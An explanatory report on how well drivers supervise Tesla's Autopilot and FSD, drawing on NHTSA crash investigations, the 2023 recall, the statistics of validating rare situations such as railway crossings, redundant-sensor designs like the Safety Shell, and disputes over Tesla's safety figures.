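The cars also issue alerts, separate from collision warnings, when their systems register the driver as not engaged. Nine of the eleven cars gave no such alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine gave none during the final period on Autopilot. NHTSA states elsewhere in the same document that only two drivers received an alert within five minutes of the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, which imply that five cars gave an alert in the last minute. By either count, most of the drivers met the car's criteria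 for engagement until shortly before they hit a stopped vehicle.

NHTSA found a similar pattern in a wider set of 191 crashes. It excluded 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or because it could not assess them definitively. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver intervened ineffectively or not at all. Detailed logs existed for 43 crashes, and in 37 of them the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. That figure is weaker evidence than the data on the eleven drivers, because a startled driver may grab the wheel just before impact.

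### Why hands on the wheel do not show attention

Tesla's cars detect hands on the wheel mainly through torque, the slight turning force of a resting hand. A driver can supply enough torque with one hand while reading a phone, and an attentive driver with a very light grip may supply too little and get an alert. Contact with the wheel is therefore only loosely related to whether the driver has noticed a fire engine ahead.

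A camera aimed at the driver's face provides better evidence because it can estimate where the driver is looking. Hands-free systems such as Ford's BlueCruise depend on such a camera. But the system still needs a time limit for looking away, because drivers have to glance at mirrors and instruments. If it allowed five seconds before giving an alert, a car at 65 mph would travel 145 metres in that time, slightly more than it needs to stop gently.

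Drivers can also look at the road without thinking about it. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that drivers could have their eyes on the road and still be "a million miles away" in their heads. Her research found that once a system takes over the steering, the brain has little to do, and many drivers rely on the system too much and stop paying attention. She concluded that no monitoring technology can force people to concentrate. A camera could still prevent crashes in which the driver is looking at a phone, but it would help less when the driver is staring ahead and daydreaming. Torque data cannot distinguish these two cases.

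### NHTSA's closing analysis

In April 2024, when it closed the Autopilot case, NHTSA reported on 956 crashes. It set aside 489 and sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- In 111, the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering and the car left the road.
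- In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, for example on a wet surface.

In its summary, NHTSA says the 489 crashes lacked data, were another driver's fault, did not involve Autopilot or were otherwise unrelated to the case. The agency's more detailed tables list 75 of them, including one fatal crash, under the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD). The 467 are therefore an incomplete count of relevant crashes in Teslas with driver assistance on.

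For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver. The last column of the table shows what a driver could have done at 65 mph with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, though the actual speeds varied.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | What an attentive driver at 65 mph could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | Stopped gently |
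| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | Stopped by braking hard, or gently with at least 6.3 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | Stopped by braking hard with at least 3.6 seconds, otherwise hit the obstacle more slowly |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | Lost little speed before impact |

The table probably overstates how much time the drivers had to react. Analysts replaying a video know where the hazard is and that the car will hit it, while a driver first has to realise that a distant vehicle is standing still. But that delay cannot explain most of the 19 cases in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more.

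NHTSA also reviewed the drivers' responses in 135 crashes. In 82% of them the driver did not brake, or braked less than a second before impact. In 78% the driver did not steer, or steered equally late. These two groups must overlap, so in at least 60% of the crashes the driver made no attempt to brake or steer, or started in the last second, when it was almost certainly too late.

The crashes after accidental overrides had a different cause. On Tesla's cars, turning the steering wheel firmly enough cancelled automatic steering but left cruise control on. The car kept its speed but no longer followed the lane, and the driver might not have realised that automatic steering was off. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. Other makers' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered and then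 resumed it automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then cancelled automatic steering, which NHTSA said could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

NHTSA's main conclusion was that Autopilot combined high control authority with weak controls on how drivers used it. Control authority is the extent to which a system can steer, brake and accelerate by itself. A system that handles long stretches of road smoothly encourages drivers to trust it, so it needs stronger checks on their attention than a system that often needs the driver to intervene. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for this combination. It also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas other makers tend to use words such as "assist".

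The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role. NHTSA had already written in 2022 that misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse predictable. Under that position, a carmaker cannot show that a car has no defect merely by arguing that the driver ignored instructions.

### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

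Tesla filed recall 23V838 on December 12, 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars. It accepted in the filing that the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting voluntarily to resolve the investigation. As the remedy, Tesla sent out an over-the-air software update in stages.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the update's five parts. Tesla enlarged the attention alerts on the Model 3 and Model Y and moved them higher on the screen. It increased monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on, and tightened the attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored alerts would lose Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.

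The fifth part dealt with accidental overrides by letting drivers choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, turning the wheel cancels cruise control as well as automatic steering, so the car slows noticeably and the driver can tell that Autopilot is off. But the setting was off by default in cars that received the update after sale, and drivers who don't know about the problem are unlikely to look for it. NHTSA's testers also found that a driver could change the setting while driving.

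NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, the day it closed the main case. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update installed, none with reported injuries (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Nine were frontal crashes, six followed a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so the update had not eliminated any of the three types.

The crash count does not show whether the update reduced the risk. Twenty crashes in four and a half months is about four a month, compared with about 17 a month in the same three groups in the year to August 2023. But the update did not reach every car at once, and NHTSA's count was preliminary. A fair comparison needs the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which the agency asked Tesla to supply week by week.

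NHTSA also tested the alerts at its vehicle research centre. With the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the sequence of warnings began between cars with the update and cars without it. The result matters for cars that have no cabin camera and for drivers who cover theirs, but it does not show how well the update works when the camera has a clear view. NHTSA noted that Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after Autopilot is turned on, and the agency planned to examine the effect.

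Tesla's first answer arrived on July 1, 2024. The company requested confidentiality for the entire response, so the public file contains no version of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of the total, had received the update by January 2026. The figure doesn't measure whether drivers paid more attention. The query still appears to be open.

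### Noticing that the car will not brake

A driver who sees a stopped truck usually expects the car to slow down, because it normally slows for traffic. The first sign of a failure is that the car has not started braking at the usual point, which is harder to notice than a bang or a flashing light.

Suppose the driver waits until the car passes the point where it would normally start to brake gently. The time left before even hard braking would be too late is

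$$W = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_{\text{gentle}}} - \frac{1}{a_{\text{hard}}}\right)$$

At the same braking rates as before, $W$ is 2.8 seconds at 65 mph. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 1.3 seconds to spare. An attentive driver at motorway speed can therefore wait for the car to act and still brake in time, though with little margin.

The margin is smaller at lower speeds. At 35 mph, $W$ falls to 1.5 seconds, which leaves no margin for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. At 23 mph, the speed of the Tesla that broke through the crossing gate in West Covina, $W$ is only 1.0 second. A driver who waited for that car to miss its normal braking point and then took 1.5 seconds to react would stop about 5 metres beyond the stop line, probably after hitting the gate. To stop safely, the driver has to brake while the car may still be about to stop by itself, as the drivers who filmed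 near misses at crossings did.

To supervise properly, a driver therefore has to overrule the car before it has made a mistake. Drivers who do this often will interrupt many manoeuvres that would have gone well and lose much of the system's benefit. Waiting makes nearly every drive more comfortable, but a driver who has learned to wait may react too late on the rare drive when the car fails. Telling drivers to "pay attention" does not address this, because a fully attentive driver can still wait too long.

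A car that starts across the tracks just before a train arrives leaves the driver even less time. If the car first slows for the crossing, the driver has good reason to think it has recognised the signal. The driver can only begin to react when the car sets off again, and if the gate is a few metres away, the time left may be about as long as a person's reaction time.

A driver notices phantom braking at once but has to decide whether the car is wrong. Pressing the accelerator ends the braking, but this is dangerous if the car has detected something the driver missed. If a car loses 15 mph in two seconds and the driver responds after 1.5 seconds, the car has already lost about 11 mph. The driver can shorten the braking but not prevent most of it, so drivers behind also have to react.

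### When the car does not know that it cannot see

When Tesla stopped using radar, it introduced the software meant to warn drivers of poor camera visibility. At 65 mph, a driver who brakes hard needs the warning at least 3.6 seconds before impact to stop in time.

NHTSA opened its inquiry into FSD in poor visibility, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes, one of them fatal. When it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026, it was examining nine crashes, and the number of cars covered had grown from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system alerted the driver too late or not at all. NHTSA also listed six more recent incidents to examine.

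An alert system that sometimes fails to warn can be worse than none if drivers come to rely on it. A driver who has seen the car warn about poor visibility may take the absence of a warning to mean that the cameras have a clear view. But the software also gives no warning when it fails to recognise that the picture is bad.

Tesla began work on an improved version on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, that version might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes the count may be missing some.

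These crashes also cast doubt on whether drivers know what is expected of them. When NHTSA opened the inquiry, it wrote that drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions for the system. In its July 2026 letter, it added that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were preventing FSD from detecting hazards, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency inferred this from the circumstances of the crashes, which is weaker evidence than interviews with the drivers. The inference is plausible, however, because drivers cannot see how the software interprets the camera image, which may be washed out even when the road looks passable through the windscreen.

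Fog and glare can also blind the driver and the cameras at the same time, which greatly weakens the driver as a safeguard. For example, suppose the system and the driver each miss 1 hazard in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1 hazard in 10,000. Now suppose that 1% of hazards appear in thick fog, where the system misses half of them and the driver independently misses a fifth. Fog alone then causes both to miss 1 hazard in 1,000, even if each still misses 1 in 100 overall.

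A driver can sometimes cope with poor visibility when the cameras cannot. Drivers can lower a sun visor or lean to one side to see past the glare, and most people slow down in fog. Catching the error depends largely on whether the driver realises they need to intervene. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how long its software takes to recognise each kind of poor visibility, to alert the driver and to hand over control. The agency also asked for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. The letter does not describe the document's contents.

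### The errors that drivers do catch

Crash records are a poor guide to how often drivers catch a system's mistakes, because a driver who brakes in time usually leaves no record. Suppose a system misses 1,000 hazards and drivers catch 990 of them. Investigators will see only the ten crashes. If the driver did nothing in eight of those, the records will show that drivers failed to react in 80% of crashes, even though they caught 99% of the hazards the system missed. The records could show the same 80% if drivers caught only half of the hazards.

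The high share of drivers in NHTSA's files who did not brake therefore does not refute the claim that drivers are usually a good safeguard. Some drivers did intervene successfully. Ford owners told NHTSA that they had braked hard when cruise control did not slow for a stopped vehicle, and several Tesla owners stopped their cars at closed crossings. Given how many miles people drive with these systems, such interventions probably far outnumber the crashes.

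Carmakers could estimate how many errors drivers catch in time by examining the times when a driver braked or steered while the system was on, then simulating what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. The estimate would be imperfect, because drivers also take over for comfort, to change route or because they are nervous, and because the simulation would depend on guesses about how the car would have behaved in the next few seconds. It would still be far more informative than crash files, which leave out every case where the driver prevented a crash.

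Tesla prefers to cite overall crash rates. A letter published by Senator Markey's office questions the data behind a claim of "85% less crashes", which is based on a revised Tesla methodology. Even a sound comparison of crash rates would measure the car and driver together. That is the right way to measure whether people are safer using the system, but it cannot show how much of the result is due to the software and how much to the driver's supervision.

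The number of crashes from missed hazards depends on how many hazards the system misses, multiplied by the share that drivers fail to catch. Suppose an update cuts the misses to a tenth, but drivers trust the car more and fail to catch 5% of them instead of 1%. Crashes would then fall by half rather than by nine-tenths. If drivers failed to catch more than 10%, crashes would increase. Nobody has published figures from Tesla's cars that show how much drivers' attention changes between software versions.

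Public records of individual crashes also reveal little about whether the driver could have caught the error. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers three more US deaths and questions what the public can learn from the redacted federal files. An entry that lists the system as engaged does not by itself show whether the driver was watching the road, received an alert or tried to brake.

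## Showing that a system is reliable in rare situations

If drivers sometimes fail to catch a system's errors, the system has to make very few, and its maker has to show this with evidence. That evidence is hard to collect for closed railway crossings, fire engines in the lane and misleading shadows, because cars rarely encounter them.

### Broken parts and inadequate designs

A car may drive through a crossing gate because of a fault, such as a loose camera cable or a memory chip that corrupts the picture. It may also do so when no part is faulty, because of a functional insufficiency, such as a detector that was never trained to recognise a thin gate arm in poor light.

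The international standard ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, including their software, while ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, covers functional insufficiencies. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) offer a simplified analogy in which ISO 21448 governs the safety of the driver, which is software, and ISO 26262 governs the more traditional machinery. Software can fall under either standard. Code that departs from its specification has a fault. But nobody can fully specify what a crossing gate looks like, so a neural network's failure to detect one usually counts as a functional insufficiency.

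Checking each part against its specification finds faults but can miss functional insufficiencies, because the specification itself may be inadequate. Insufficiencies also seem to be more common than faults. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that attributed 69% of automated-system disengagements during test drives to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults. These were test vehicles with supervising drivers, so the shares may differ in customers' cars.

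### A lowered gate at dusk

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, test how the system responds to them and change the design, repeating these steps until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The example below uses invented test results for a lowered crossing gate at dusk.

The engineers start by working out why dusk might be difficult. In low light, the camera uses a slower shutter, which blurs a moving scene, and the crossing arm covers only a few pixels even in a sharp image. The red lamps may stand out better than at noon, but a red sky or a row of brake lights could make them hard to pick out. Crash reports and recordings from customers' cars may reveal other difficulties.

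Testers then put a gate on a test track and drive towards it in different light and at different speeds. Suppose the car recognises the gate's arm from 45 metres at noon but only from 12 metres at dusk. At dusk, a car travelling at 23 mph can stop in time only by braking hard. At 35 mph, it would hit the arm at about 20 mph even if it braked hard.

To fix this, the engineers could retrain the detector on pictures of gates at dusk or add crossings to the car's map. They could also narrow the operational design domain and require the driver to take over before every crossing after sunset. A detector retrained to find faint horizontal bars may also find them in branches and shadows, so the second round of tests has to include harmless scenes as well as gates.

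The final argument needs a limit on risk. Vaicenavicius and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}[H] < \varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the harm per mile or per hour of driving, $\mathbb{E}[H]$ is its average, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that society will accept. For the gate, the average harm per mile depends on how often the car meets a closed crossing, how often it fails to stop, how often the driver fails to intervene, and how bad the result is. Suppose the engineers conclude that the car may fail to stop at no more than one closed crossing in 100,000. They still have to show that it meets this target.

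### Why miles are a poor measure

Suppose the car fails at each closed crossing with probability $p$, independently of what happened at the others. The probability of passing $n$ crossings without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

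$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By a statistical rule called the rule of three, a car must handle about 300,000 closed railway crossings without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails at fewer than 1 in 100,000. Assuming the car meets a closed crossing every 1,000 miles, that takes 300 million miles. A hundred test cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would need 30 years.

A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 encounters. Even a car with a failure rate one-tenth of the target would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 encounters.

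Customers could cover the distance much faster. The 3.2 million Teslas in NHTSA's poor-visibility investigation would each need to drive fewer than 100 miles. But a car can drive any number of motorway miles without meeting a closed crossing. On other roads, careful drivers often brake before anyone can tell whether the car would have stopped, so the encounter can't be counted as a success or a failure. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also object on moral grounds that testing on public roads exposes people to an unknown risk.

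The encounters are not independent either, because many drivers pass the same crossing every day. Suppose the 300,000 failure-free encounters came from 500 crossings, and that whether the car fails depends entirely on a crossing's layout. The evidence would then amount to 500 trials, and the car might still fail at up to 0.6% of all crossings. An average over all conditions can also hide a weakness at dusk. If 1% of the encounters happened at dusk, those 3,000 encounters would show only that the failure rate at dusk is below 1 in 1,000.

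### Staged and simulated encounters

Testers can avoid most of the driving by staging the encounters they need to test. At two minutes each, they could run 3,000 approaches to a gate at dusk in about 100 hours of track time. But if the car failed once in 1,000 approaches at dusk, and 1% of closed crossings occur at dusk, those failures alone would reach the overall limit of 1 in 100,000. Dusk would therefore need a stricter limit, and more tests to show that the car meets it.

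This shortcut assumes that the testers know how often each condition occurs on real roads and that the staged encounters resemble real ones. Tests on a track with two gates provide good evidence about those gates, but not necessarily about others.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues show how to divide the argument into parts that engineers can check separately. In their example, a car drives along a straight road on which stationary objects sometimes appear, and the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If traffic data show fewer than one object per 100 km, and tests show that the car fails to detect fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them in time, the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per km, which meets the target. If the engineers change the camera, they can reuse the traffic data. The conclusion is less certain than either part, since two estimates that each have 97.5% confidence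 guarantee only 95% confidence in the combined result.

In the example, the researchers assume that a detector's errors in successive camera frames may all coincide, because the frames show the same object in much the same light. If the detector misses an object in 1% of frames, they therefore put the chance of missing it in ten frames running at 1%. If the errors were independent, this would happen only once in $10^{20}$ approaches.

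They treat false alarms less cautiously because their imaginary road has no other traffic, so a car that brakes all the time is "functionally useless, but never unsafe". On a real road, a safety argument has to limit both kinds of error.

A simulator can run 300,000 approaches to a gate in an afternoon, given enough computers. If the car fails in none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulated world. If the simulated dusk is clearer than a real one, that bound may not apply to real roads. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can build an accurate enough model and prove its accuracy. Engineers can check part of the model by repeating track tests in the simulator and comparing the distances at which the car detects the gate. Agreement on a dry evening would be only weak evidence of agreement in rain.

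Staged and simulated tests also leave out situations that nobody has thought of. Hanselaar and colleagues call these a "heavy tail" because each one adds very little risk, but there are so many that together they make up a significant part of daily driving. The researchers mention a study of improved pedestrian detection whose first illustration shows a partly hidden pedestrian that the improved system missed.

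### Sensors that fail together

Redundant sensors could reduce the amount of testing needed if they fail independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 closed gate in 1,000, independently of each other, and the car stops if either detects the gate. Both then miss only 1 gate in 1,000,000, which is ten times better than the target of 1 in 100,000, and testing each sensor separately takes only a few thousand trials.

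Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each sensor's misses comes from a cause that affects both at once, such as heavy spray from a lorry. With $p$ as the miss rate of each sensor, the probability that both miss is

$$P = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2p^2$$

The first term is the probability that both sensors miss a gate because of a shared cause, and the second is the probability that they both miss it by coincidence. With $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, both sensors miss about 1 gate in 10,000, which is 100 times as many as if their failures were independent. Even if only 1% of the misses share a cause, both sensors miss 1.1 gates in 100,000, slightly over the target. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would make coincidental misses rarer but not those with a shared cause.

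A low sun can blind several cameras facing the same way at once, which is a particular concern for cars that have relied on cameras alone since 2021. Sensors of different types can also fail together, because mud may cover both or their software may have been trained on recordings that contain no crossing gates at dusk. Testing for such shared causes again requires a very large number of trials. Showing directly that two sensors fail together less than once in 100,000 encounters would take about 300,000 trials of both sensors in which they never both miss.

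### The Safety Shell

A car with several driving systems also needs a way to decide what to do when their outputs conflict. Hanselaar and colleagues designed the Safety Shell to make that decision in cars without a supervising driver. It combines two or more complete driving systems, called channels, each of which models the surroundings and plans a path independently.

The Shell checks every planned path against every channel's picture ten times a second, so one channel can reveal a danger in another's plan. The Shell then calculates how long the car can continue before it would need an emergency manoeuvre to avoid the danger. While there is plenty of time, the car stays with its preferred channel, which may still correct itself. As the time runs out, the car switches to another channel that has a safe path. If no other channel has one and no more than 0.4 seconds remain, the car makes an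 emergency stop.

In one simulated test, the first channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second placed the same person at the edge, about to cross. With 1.6 seconds left, the car kept to the first channel's plan. At 1.5 seconds, the point at which the Shell would accept the second channel, the car switched and continued safely.

The team compared the Shell with four other arrangements in simulations at 29 to 90 km/h. In the table, the first two columns of results show the share of runs that ended in a collision. The last column shows the peak braking when the second channel falsely detected a pedestrian in the lane.

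| Arrangement | One channel misses an object | Two channels miss the same object | Braking for a false pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, no check | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| A second system can trigger an emergency stop | 0% | 100% | 8 m/s² |
| The planner avoids everything either system detects | 0% | 100% | 0.6 m/s² |
| Two extra systems can force the car to brake | 0% | 0% | 8 m/s² |
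| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 0% | 0.2 m/s² |

When two channels had the same blind spot, the two-channel Shell crashed every time, as did the simpler designs. The three-channel version avoided every collision because the researchers had left its third channel unaffected. Its 0% collision rate is therefore good evidence that the switching works when one channel is right, but it doesn't show how often one will be right on a real road.

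The Shell handled the false pedestrian much better than a design that can only stop, because its channels can plan a way around an obstacle, so it hardly needed to brake. At a railway crossing, however, driving around a lowered gate would be very dangerous. The Shell's risk calculation can count a broken traffic rule as harm, which might prevent this, but none of the ten test situations involved a crossing. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a simple emergency stop on a railway crossing is no solution either.

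The simulated channels also predicted other road users' movements perfectly for three seconds, except where the researchers introduced an error. They know of no method for measuring how different two channels are, and they write that extending their conclusions to all driving would be a fallacy.

### Retesting after an update

A software update weakens the evidence from earlier tests because they were run on a different version. According to Vaicenavicius and colleagues, changing most parts of the system means, in principle, starting road validation again. It is especially hard to change one behavior of a neural network without affecting others, because the network stores everything it has learned in one large set of numbers. Training it on railway crossing gates at dusk, for example, may alter its response to shadows at noon.

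Former Tesla employees told Reuters, in an investigation that Carrier Management reprinted in May 2026, that each FSD update improved some driving behaviours and made others worse. Screens in Tesla's Utah office showed the average distance between driver interventions, which one former employee said went "up and down like the stock market". Tesla also started a project on railway crossings after news reports of failures there. These accounts come from a few people who saw only part of the data, but they offer a plausible explanation for why failures at crossings recurred across several versions.

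The usual safeguard is regression testing, in which engineers keep a recording of every known failure and run each new version of the software on the whole collection before releasing it. If they also use those recordings for training, the software may learn only those particular scenes, so they need to hold some back for testing. Also, if the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the rest of the video no longer matches what the car's camera would have recorded. A simulator can generate the missing views, but only as accurately as its model allows.

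Waiting for results from the road to show whether an update is safe would take far too long. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000 closed crossings. Over 300,000 such crossings, the expected number of failures rises from three to six. But the old version would have produced six or more by chance about 8% of the time, so engineers could not be confident that the update had made the car worse.

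### Which crashes become public

People outside the companies depend largely on the crash reports that makers file with NHTSA. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, requires makers to report a crash on a US public road if a Level 2 system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being hit. Makers must report within five days of learning of the crash. A car can count as involved without touching anything if someone alleges that its braking contributed to a collision between other road users, so the order can cover a serious pile-up blamed on phantom braking.

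Many failures at crossings fall outside these reporting rules. If a car crashes through a gate, its maker need not report it if no airbag opens and nobody is hit or goes to hospital. Near misses and false braking without a collision are also exempt.

Manufacturers report only the crashes they hear about, and manufacturers whose cars transmit crash data automatically hear about more of them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page therefore warns against treating the reports as statistically representative.

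The order does not require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's driver-assistance crashes reached a record 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without the mileage, readers cannot tell whether the systems had become more dangerous or people had used them more. In the pseudonymous newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. Motorhead counts 414 airbag crashes off the highway in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160%. The share of FSD miles driven off the highway also reportedly rose from 36% to 42%. If driving off the highway caused three times as many crashes per mile as highway driving, this shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 7%. That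 is too little to explain a large increase in the rate, but the newsletter is weak evidence that there was one.

Some commenters asked NHTSA to require mileage, near misses and independent verification. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency declined, citing the burden on companies. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way to compare technologies, and noted that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This design is reasonable for finding defects, but it doesn't give everyone else the mileage needed to calculate a failure rate.

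The order also lets companies ask NHTSA to withhold the three items that Tesla redacted after its two fatal freeway crashes, including the written account of the crash. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote that only Tesla does this regularly, and asked why NHTSA lets it redact "all details" of its crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). That phrase overstates the problem, because the car's model, the month, the type of road and the kind of object struck remain public. For rare situations, though, the written account matters most, because without it a crossing gate may be indistinguishable from any other fixed object. Popa reports that the file behind the Dutch approval of Tesla's system is also sealed.

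### The dispute over Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla reported in November 2025 that drivers using FSD in North America travelled about 5 million miles per major collision (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). The company says this makes FSD seven times safer than the average US driver. Earlier that year, its executives had claimed it was ten times safer.

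The Reuters investigation and the senators' letter of June 16 both criticize this comparison with the US average. The table lists their main objections next to Tesla's method.

| Issue | Tesla's method | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Counts its own crashes by airbag deployment, but the national ones by whether a vehicle needed towing | Many cars need towing after crashes too mild to set off an airbag |
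| Age of cars | Compares Teslas, on average 4.1 years old, with all US vehicles, on average 12.8 | Newer cars of every make have better safety features |
| Time limit | Counts crashes up to 5 seconds after FSD is off | NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds, because a driver may take over just before a crash |
| Lost data | Relies on data the car transmits | A severe crash can destroy the transmitter |

Tesla's advantage is much smaller when crashes of similar severity are compared. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the older comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and the advantage fell from ten times to about three. The same correction would reduce the newer figure of seven to a little over two, but that is a rough guess because the older figure also included Autopilot. Tesla defends the tow-away data as the closest match to its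 own major collisions, but this defence is weak because the same federal data include a category for airbag crashes.

Tesla makes a better argument when it compares FSD with manually driven Teslas, a comparison it calls the "most direct and statistically valid" one. Both groups use similar cars and the same crash detection, so most objections about vehicle age and crash severity don't apply.

The comparison is still biased because drivers choose when to use FSD. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and difficult roads have five times as many crashes per mile as easy ones. If 90% of FSD miles are easy but only 50% of manual miles are, manual driving will have about twice as many crashes per mile. Tesla separates highways from other roads, which removes part of this bias, but a driver may still switch FSD off at a confusing junction. The five-second limit adds to the bias because some crashes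 that follow a late takeover count as manual driving.

The comparison with the US average is even weaker when Tesla breaks it down by type of road. The national data have no matching breakdown, so Tesla used the proportions from its own manually driven cars. However, many people never report minor crashes to the police, which makes the average US driver look safer than they are and may put Tesla at a disadvantage in the comparison.

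In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman dismissed the November report as "marketing puffery". The criticisms are good reason to distrust Tesla's figures for how many times safer FSD is, but they do not show that supervised FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

*Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla also presented its self-published figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. In September, Tesla released European results reporting 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres (63 million miles), according to *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026). If the cars met one closed crossing per 1,000 miles, they would have met about 63,000 over that distance. Even if they had stopped at every one unaided, we could conclude from the rule of three only that the failure rate was below about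 1 in 21,000.

An overall crash rate can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Crossing accidents cause fewer than 1 in 100 US road deaths, so a system that doubled them could still look much safer than the average driver. A count of the closed crossings a system encountered, with the share at which the driver had to brake, would be far better evidence about crossings than collisions per mile. Tesla already counts lane changes, and its *Article 39* page analyses 513 million of them made by FSD in North America.
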